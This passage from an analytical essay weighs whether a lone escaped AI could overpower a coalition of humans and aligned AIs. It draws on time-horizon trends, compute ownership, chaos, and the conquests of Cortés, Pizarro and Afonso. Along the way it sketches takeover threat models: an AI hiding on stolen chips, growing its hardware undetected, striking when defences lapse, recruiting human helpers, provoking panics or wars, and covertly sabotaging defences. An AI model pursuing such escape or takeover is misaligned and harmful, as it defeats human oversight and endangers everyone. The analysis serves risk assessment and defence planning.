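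Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could also make people harder to manipulate, since an AI could not always predict how someone would react. This would mainly protect against precise, long-term control of a particular person. Someone who sends a fraudulent message to 10,000 employees needs only one of them to believe it and does not need to predict which one.

### From unpredictability to limited power

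*Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues that chaos would leave a superintelligence only slightly more powerful than people. Its reasoning is that an agent gets what it wants by predicting the results of its actions, and much of the world is so chaotic that even enormous gains in knowledge extend those predictions only slightly. It acknowledges that small advantages can still be valuable. A trader who can predict prices five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market.

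The first step is the weakest, because agents can choose what they need to predict. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. Good players can keep this up for a very long time, although they could not predict a dozen bounces between the posts. Similarly, an AI could choose plans that depend on stolen passwords over ones that depend on the outcome of an election.

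An agent can also control a system it cannot predict far ahead, if it can keep correcting the system. Suppose a machine could catch the pinball after every bounce and reposition it to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the machine would then reduce it again. The machine could control the ball for a thousand bounces while predicting only one bounce ahead at a time. Engineers use the same principle to hold hot, turbulent gas in place inside experimental fusion reactors.

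According to AI Impacts, this kind of control requires the controller to influence whatever the chaos is magnifying and to act before the error grows too large. In the brain, this might mean adjusting individual atoms if chaos magnifies uncertainty at every scale. If some intermediate scale is not chaotic, the controller could ignore everything smaller.

In a conflict, fast reactions and good access can therefore replace long-range prediction. The lone AI would probably react faster, but it needs up-to-date information and some way to intervene, and each intervention could reveal it. The coalition controls most of the cameras, networks and police forces, so it has more opportunities to correct its mistakes, but it will waste them if a committee has to approve every response.

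Humans dominate other animals, which they could not do if chaos prevented a large advantage in intelligence from becoming a large advantage in power. Storms, droughts and diseases are at least as unpredictable for wolves as for people, but people still decide where wolves can live.

AI found a way to improve hurricane forecasting even though scientists had already studied it intensively for decades. This counts against the argument that humans have already found most of the world's predictable patterns, leaving few for a smarter system to discover. Nobody knows how many useful patterns remain in other fields.

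Chaos rules out a superintelligence that foresees every event for years and sets a perfect plan in motion. A real AI would have to watch what happened and change its plans, which would give the coalition chances to notice it.

### Whom randomness helps

Luck brings the odds in a single contest closer to even. Suppose the stronger side would win by 3 points on average, and luck follows a bell curve. If luck typically moves the result by 1 point in either direction, the weaker side wins about 0.1% of the time. That rises to 16% if luck typically moves the result by 3 points, and to 38% if it moves the result by 10. The side that expects to lose should therefore welcome confusion that its opponent should try to prevent.

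Either side could expect to lose. A lone AI with too few resources for a direct fight might start a financial panic or a war between two coalition members and look for an opening, without knowing how events would develop. This is safer if it has hidden copies that will survive a bad result. But disorder can also cut off the electricity and spare parts its own computers need, and the AI would need stability to hold power afterwards.

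Skill matters more over many contests than in a single one, as in a long chess match. The more capable side therefore benefits from many small contests, such as trades or business deals, if it can survive losing many of them. A side that needs only one lucky success may prefer more randomness.

The coalition can also create randomness that its opponent cannot predict. Suppose inspectors visit 10 of the world's 100 largest data centres each week and choose them with a physical source of randomness, such as dice. An AI hiding in one of these centres has a 0.4% chance of avoiding a visit for a year (0.9⁵² ≈ 0.004), however intelligent it is and however often it moves between them. Its intelligence would still help it deceive the inspectors when they arrived, or find out where they were going once they had rolled the dice.

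## How large the two gaps are likely to be

Random inspections work equally well against any opponent, but most of the coalition's other advantages depend on the size of the capability gap and the resource ratio. Nobody has measured the capability gap directly. The closest substitute is the length of the tasks each AI can complete.

### Converting a lead in months into a factor

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the experts' times. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a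 person's.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If a doubling takes *T* months, a lead of *L* months multiplies the horizon by

$$2^{L/T}$$

With *T* = 3.6, a six-month lead gives a factor of 3.2 and a twelve-month lead gives a factor of 10. A lead of about two years would give a factor of 99.

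The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it using different ways of handling the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and it never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that changed every model's horizon by the same factor would not affect the ratio between two of them.

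### Why a longer horizon is not the same as more power

A model with ten times the horizon does not achieve ten times as much. Suppose the odds of success fall in proportion to a task's length. A model with horizon *h* then completes a task of length *t* with probability

$$p = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

On a task that the weaker model completes half the time, a model with ten times its horizon succeeds 91% of the time. The weaker model can beat that rate with four tries, if the tries are independent and someone can tell which one worked. On a task 100 times as long as the weaker model's horizon, the weaker model succeeds 1% of the time and the stronger one 9%, so the weaker model needs about ten tries to match one try by the stronger model. A year's lead is therefore worth at most ten tries here, and a coalition with 99 times the computing power can make 99.

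Real tasks are less favourable to the coalition. According to METR, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon and failed every time on another third. Extra copies would not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

The horizon also leaves out what a model costs to run, although the capability gap is a lead per unit of resources. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most have no opponent trying to make the model fail. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model could therefore be far ahead of its rivals at writing attack software but no better at winning allies or running a factory.

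AI models are particularly weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. If real work reduced every model's horizon by the same factor, the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. At that slower rate, a six-month lead multiplies the horizon by less than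 3.2.

### How far behind the other models are

The leading American models are close together in capability. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports scores on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index does not measure how many times more capable one model is than another, and models with similar scores are hard to rank. Epoch gives Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

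Chinese models are further behind. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang, puts the American lead at six to nine months, which corresponds to a factor of 3.2 to 5.7 in time horizon. The same range is a reasonable guess for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the best of them are Chinese.

A model that is months behind can still do serious damage. In a controlled test by Epoch, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used published security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. It did not manage the same with Chrome.

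These comparisons cover public models, but the lone AI might be unreleased. The gap also depends on which models the coalition still trusts. If a developer's newest model turned out to be unaligned, the developer would have no good reason to rely on the many other copies of it, so the coalition would have to use an older model or a competitor's.

### How acceleration widens the gap

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of interviews and analysis of internal data at the company. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

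Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For models from all developers together, the figure is 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Epoch AI also found an acceleration on several public measures, but cautions that these measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

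Faster progress makes each month of lead worth more:

| Lead | Horizon doubles every 7.2 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 3.2 | 10 | 102 |
| 24 months | 10 | 102 | about 10,000 |

The 3.6-month figure probably includes some of the acceleration METR found, so the last column describes a further doubling of speed. That column also assumes the followers stay the same number of months behind, which means they speed up too.

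If only the leader speeds up, its lead in months grows as well. Suppose it starts six months ahead and then improves twice as fast as its rivals. After a year it is 18 months ahead, measured at the rivals' pace, and the factor has risen from 3.2 to 32.

Computing power limits how much extra research labour can speed up AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much more labour it takes to double the overall pace. Progress also comes from using more computing power for training, so algorithms alone would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise four- to ninefold. After allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra suggests that AI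 now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally report a figure of about 12.

In the same simple model, an escaped AI with 1% of all computing power could run one experiment for every 99 that the coalition runs, and one copy of itself for every 99 of the coalition's researchers. To improve its algorithms as fast as a coalition that pooled its research, each copy would need to be about 9,800 times as productive as one of those researchers. A large company's own system is much better placed to widen the gap, and rival companies do not pool their research.

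### Who has the computing power

Analysts usually count AI computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total in January at just over 15 million. Liang reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) that the 60 or so largest sites had about 12 million in July, or 27% of the total, which implies about 44 million worldwide. The total would have risen less at the growth rate of 3.3 times a year that Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Some of the sites were still under construction, so 44 million may be too high.

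About 72% of the computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most of the five, so it must have more than 14% of the world total.

The companies that use AI hardware often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, according to Epoch AI, so the owners could switch it off. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 equivalent costs $2 an hour to rent, that would pay for about 2.3 million of them for the quarter, or 5% of the total.

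These figures give a rough idea of what a lone AI could command:

| What the lone AI controls | Share of world AI computing power | Resource ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 stolen or rented H100s | 0.002% | about 44,000 |
| One average site among the 60 largest | 0.45% | about 220 |
| Everything a developer like Anthropic rents | about 5% | about 19 |
| Everything in China | about 10% | about 9 |
| Everything Google owns | over 14% | under 6 |

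The ratio of 99 used so far therefore falls between the ratios for one very large data centre and for a whole leading developer. An AI that had just escaped would probably start in the table's first row, and would have to grow a great deal without anyone noticing. The table covers only computing power, and the coalition's lead in factories, soldiers and land would be far greater.

### How many copies the newcomer could run

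Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies uses figures from an earlier report by Cotra. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\text{ seconds} \approx 320\text{ million years}$$

or 320 million copies for a year each.

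Those inputs are for a future system. Developers do not publish the figures for today's leading models, but 10²⁷ operations is a plausible guess for training. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about two trillion operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, that is 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same as Karnofsky's figure. The computation used for training would then be enough to run about 320,000 copies for a year, a thousand times fewer than in the original estimate.

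If training took 100 days, the same machines could run about 1.2 million copies at once. The true number is probably lower, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training a model. But their efficiency at generating text is rising. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw computing power grew only 2.6× over the same period, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much work for AI agents.

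A reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that a developer who had spent its whole budget on training could not afford to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that a system this valuable would soon attract the money to run them.

A million expert copies would far outnumber the staff of any AI company, so the newcomer could be the larger side in a contest with human specialists. If the coalition has its own AIs, which side is larger depends on how many of those AIs are working on defence. Training on this scale in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100s running at 40% capacity, or 0.7% of the world total. If the coalition used every chip it had, it could run about 150 copies of a similar model for each of the newcomer's. If it assigned only 0.1% of the world's chips to defence, the newcomer would outnumber its defenders by more than six to one.

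Restricting AI may not solve this problem. Karnofsky also considers a cautious world that lets advanced AI use only a tiny fraction of the available hardware. In that world, an escaped AI would find plenty of chips to rent and few competitors able to use them as effectively.

### Three cases

| Case | Example | Capability gap, by time horizon | Resource ratio | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
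| Small gap, large ratio | An AI six months ahead takes over one very large data centre | 3.2 | 220 | Believers in gradual progress |
| Large gap, large ratio | An AI two years ahead takes over the same data centre | 102 | 220 | People who expect a sudden breakthrough |
| Widening gap | An AI with a leading developer's hardware starts six months ahead and improves twice as fast as its rivals | 3.2, rising to 32 after a year | 19 | People who expect AI to speed up AI research |

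In the first case, the lone AI falls short of parity by a factor of about 70, even if a longer horizon translates fully into capability. Naam's evidence supports this case, since a lead of a few months gives little advantage when progress on real work is slow. The AI could still do harm, but only if the contest depended on one brilliant result or the coalition failed to act.

The second case is much closer. To match the coalition, the AI would need about twice its capability if strength is proportional to resources, but hundreds of times its capability under Lanchester's square law. No leading developer today is close to two years ahead of the others, so a two-year gap would require a discovery that rivals could not quickly copy. MIRI considers such a jump plausible.

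Cotra's reading of METR's report makes the third case more likely. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, largely agrees, but allows that the estimates may be wrong or that progress may hit a bottleneck. In the example, the capability gap exceeds the resource ratio after about nine months, so the coalition would do better to act early. Even with fast progress, the gap would be small if the nearest rival were close behind. If horizons doubled every 1.8 months and the rival were one month behind, the leader's horizon would be about 1.5 times as long as the rival's.

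The resource ratio could shrink too. *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports chip analyst Dylan Patel's forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's available AI computing power by 2028. If each had a quarter of the total, an AI that took over one company's share would face a ratio of only 3, and a six-month lead at today's pace would offset it.

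## How far these findings apply to a real conflict

Handicap games leave out secrets, inventions, surprise attacks and the time that physical work takes. In a real conflict, some of these help the smarter side and others help the larger one.

### Secrets, helpers and timing

A lone AI can hide, but it risks being found every month it spends growing. Suppose it starts on 1,000 stolen chips, doubles its hardware every two months, and wants about two million chips, roughly what a leading developer rents. It needs 11 doublings, which take 22 months. If investigators have a 10% chance of finding it each month, it has about a 10% chance of reaching its target (0.9²² ≈ 0.10). Better concealment could greatly improve its odds, since cutting the monthly risk to 2% raises that chance to 64%. Both estimates hold the monthly risk constant, but it would probably rise as the AI grew.

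Deception helps the AI because the coalition first has to realise it has an enemy. Suppose a thousand suspicious incidents a year have innocent causes and one is caused by a hostile AI. Investigators who shut down a data centre after every incident would be wrong almost every time, and the owners would soon stop cooperating.

New technology also favours the smarter side, since one invention can make much of the other side's equipment useless until that side copies or counters it. The AI can recruit helpers too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers the objection that an AI has no body by writing that it could take control of existing robots or speed up the development of new ones, and that people already do plenty of work for someone they have never met.

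The AI may also be able to choose when to strike. If the coalition's defences work properly on 95% of days, an attack on a random day will probably face them. But an AI that can tell when the defences aren't working properly will wait for one of those days to attack.

### Power supplies and slow physical work

The coalition's main advantages are physical. It owns most of the data centres and the power lines that supply them, and switching off a data centre doesn't require much intelligence. Early detection makes this control much more useful. After six months, the AI in the example above has 8,000 chips, which might fit in one building. After 22 months it has two million, probably spread over many countries. Shutting down every data centre at that point would also shut down the AIs the coalition needs to search for surviving copies.

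Physical work takes time however clever the planner is. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase III trial of a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase III is usually the last stage before approval, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold in three years, but doctors would still have to wait to see how the patients' lungs changed.

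The drug trial probably overstates the delay an attacker would face, because regulators cause part of that delay and an unaligned AI would ignore them. Doing harm also takes less testing than showing that a medicine is safe. But to keep control after an attack, the AI would need working power stations, chip factories and machines to repair them. The coalition already has these, and the AI could not build all of them quickly in secret. The coalition's new defences would also take time to build, so it benefits most from the AI's delay if it starts building them before the attack.

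### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* offers a general way to think about such delays. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots helps little when it has no spare planes. Economists call this a low marginal return to pilots. Amodei suggests similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

He lists five things that can limit the return on intelligence. The outside world moves at its own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, people and laws can block action, and nothing can break the laws of physics. Most of these limits loosen with time, because intelligence can be used to find ways around them. For example, researchers might develop a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals.

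Amodei expects high returns to intelligence in parts of biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. A lone AI might find a few ideas of this kind that need little equipment, but it would still face limits that slow it down when it tried to replace an industrial economy.

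Amodei's view of the danger shows how much the balance depends on numbers. *The Adolescence of Technology* imagines a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who take ten mental actions for every one that anyone else takes. Amodei thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, though he also thinks people have good odds of overcoming the risks if they act decisively. The country has a large population as well as a large capability advantage, which makes it a much stronger opponent than an AI running on a few thousand stolen chips. The rest of the world in this comparison also has no similar geniuses of its own.

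### Why good AIs might fail to stop a bad one

People and laws, the fourth of Amodei's limits, constrain an aligned AI more than an unaligned one. This difference is part of Steven Byrnes's case that good AGIs could fail to stop an out-of-control one. In a passage Ra quotes in a comment, Byrnes writes that out-of-control AGIs could steal resources, spread lies and start wars, and would not have to coordinate people who disagree with each other.

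Byrnes lists a shortage of resources alongside owners' distrust and the advantage of attack over defence. Distrust can cause a shortage. A coalition that owns 99% of the world's chips gives up most of its advantage if it lets its defensive AIs use only a few of them and requires a person to approve every step. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He considers drastic ways to prevent dangerous AGIs, as well as a huge defence system that people might build after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He thinks such measures are unlikely, partly because responsible people are reluctant to use AGIs aggressively and partly because a small mistake could be disastrous.

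The post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that Byrnes's scenario, an all-out attack by a misaligned AGI before society has strengthened its defences, is less likely because developers will probably get AGIs to follow instructions. The danger would then come from the people giving the instructions. As more groups acquired AGIs that could improve themselves, the first group to order an attack would probably win, and ruthless people would be the quickest to give that order.

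The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of groups. If each group independently has a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 9% with nine groups and 63% with a hundred. The post compares this with the nuclear standoff, which has involved only nine states so far. Its author thinks the world could survive for a while with a handful of AGIs under different governments, though not indefinitely.

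A commenter objected that if the first attacker can defeat everyone and prevent new rivals from appearing, a well-meaning group with the first AGI could use the same abilities to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. If that is too difficult, the commenter argued, the first attacker cannot secure its victory either. The author agreed that the abilities are the same, but replied that more ethical people would hold back from acts that risk mass destruction.

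That reply is strongest when the only way to stop an opponent is violent. A coalition with most of the world's resources has milder options while the threat is small, such as inspecting data centres and refusing to sell chips. Restraint and distrust then harm the coalition less, as long as its members agree beforehand on when their AIs may act without asking.

### Buterin's defenders and Kokotajlo's answers

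Vitalik Buterin is more optimistic about defence in his response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, misaligned AIs gain the trust of governments, take over the economy and then kill almost everyone with engineered diseases. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay and answered it point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

Buterin mainly objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

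For disease, he guesses that cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would then spread to fewer than one on average, and an outbreak would die out. These figures assume that nearly everyone has the equipment.

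In computer security, Buterin expects developers with good AI to find almost every serious flaw before they release a program, much as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts when both sides invest heavily. To counter persuasion, he wants each person to have a loyal AI that checks what they read, so that a brilliant persuader would face a person helped by a slightly less brilliant analyst. He does not claim that the defenders would win completely, but a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose. It would not deter one that expected its developer to replace it.

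Kokotajlo agrees that a rival aligned AI, with a company behind it, could prepare in time to defeat any particular attack. But he fears that defenders six months behind would still lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or find a way to sabotage their defences. He would be less worried if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. At least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months.

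His second answer is that countries might prevent a sudden, clean victory and still lose the war that followed. Even if France protected its power grid and networks perfectly, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones that the AI had built in the United States and China. By then, Kokotajlo writes, the AI would be the better player and also have the better cards.

So the two men are largely discussing different resource ratios. Buterin's defenders have broadly similar technology, separate police forces and AIs that the enemy does not control. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies have merged with their rivals or crushed them, and the misaligned AIs run the two largest economies, which makes them the larger side as well as the smarter one. Abram Demski makes the same point in a comment. If all the best AIs are allied, they would also design the defences, and could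 secretly do it badly.

The disagreement about a six-month lead is more relevant to whether one AI can defeat many. The researcher Tom Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that if the physical infrastructure for defence or takeover takes years to build, a delay of six months seems manageable. This argument is persuasive for an attack that needs factories, but much less so for one that needs only a new idea. A six-month lead might also grow quickly. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that whoever made a sudden breakthrough first could use it to find further improvements before anyone else.

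### Whether long-term strategy rewards intelligence

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman question whether a smarter AI would plan a takeover much better than people could. They compare an AI that plans for years with people who use AIs for shorter tasks. They count designing a bridge or writing a program as short-term work, because other people can judge the result on its own merits. They count running a country as long-term work, because nobody can judge a strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

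They think intelligence helps less with long-term work because distant events are hard to predict. Long-term work is also hard to learn. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, an AI gets useful feedback on 60% of ten-step attempts but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts. A company's board can check advice that should raise next year's sales, but it would have to trust a strategy justified only by an enormous tree of possible moves.

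One reader objected that the AI needs to find only one long-term plan that gives it a large advantage, so defending the argument would require showing that no such plan exists. Another pointed out that science often rewards people who think far ahead, while many chief executives worry about the next quarter. This weakens the comparison between scientists and leaders that supports part of the argument.

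AI has also moved well past the systems that Barak and Edelman described. When they wrote, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) had worked mainly in games. Agents can now finish projects as large as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but they remain much weaker where success depends on judgement. This still partly fits their prediction, although the tasks that AI does well are no longer very short.

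Even if the prediction is right, the coalition can rely on it only when the two sides are about equally good at short tasks. An AI that was far better at engineering and software might win with an ordinary strategy, just as a country with much better weapons can win under an average general. Barak and Edelman also think AI could help people build software with mathematically proven security. This would strengthen the coalition on the tasks where its opponent's intelligence would otherwise help most.

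### Three small forces that beat large ones

History provides a rough test, because small forces have sometimes conquered much larger societies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three cases from the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI would not need overwhelming superiority to take over the world.

| Commander | European force | Opponent | Conditions that helped | Result |
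|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men at first | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Local revolt and smallpox | Took the capital in about two years |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers at first | The larger Inca empire | Civil war and plague | Soon held the capital, but needed about 40 years to secure the empire |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Several wealthy powers around the Indian Ocean | Local conflicts and better ships | Seized strategic ports for Portugal by 1513 |

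Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of these conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest to the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for a century, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. Both men took an emperor hostage, which Pizarro's opponents did not expect.

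Allies seem to have mattered even more in Mexico. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had. By the final assault in 1521, he had recruited enough of the empire's enemies to make the two sides similar in size. About 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies fought 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

The effect of disease is harder to judge. The historian Alfred Crosby and the geographer Jared Diamond, among others, consider it central to the European conquest of the Americas. Kokotajlo first responded to this criticism by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. If smallpox had destroyed nine-tenths of Aztec strength, odds of a thousand to one would still have been a hundred to one, and smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies. But an epidemic that kills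 commanders and breaks up armies can do more damage than the number of deaths suggests.

Afonso's victories are the best evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because neither plague nor civil war explains them and his enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. His ships, armour and cannons were better, though not hugely so. But he also had a smaller goal. A fleet that controls a few harbours can dominate trade without governing the empires behind them, so his success is weaker evidence about taking over the world.

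Selection bias may also limit these findings. Kokotajlo argues that he did not just pick the lucky cases, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But some smaller expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached safety in Mexico. Spain could send another expedition after losing one, but a lone AI could try again only if it had copies that the coalition could not find.

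### Intelligence, technology or divided opponents

The conquests of the Aztecs and Incas fit the broader idea of a capability gap because experience helped the Europeans choose better actions with what they had, although the Europeans were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence could give an AI the same benefit, even though it would have no practice at taking over the world. Unlike the Aztecs and Incas, the coalition's members can read about these conquests and prepare for similar tactics.

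In Mexico and Peru, the invaders probably won mainly because their opponents were divided. Steel, horses and gunpowder kept them alive long enough to exploit those divisions, and diplomatic skill helped them work out whom to approach. In the Indian Ocean, ships and weapons seem to have mattered more. In none of the three cases did a small force defeat an opponent that was united, understood the threat and had similar technology, which are the conditions Buterin hopes to create.

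The Spanish later broke their treaties with the allies who had made Cortés's victory possible, and took control of the whole region. In Peru, Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a revolt. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, and he retreated as his followers grew discouraged. By then many of the Inca empire's people were fighting on the Spanish side.
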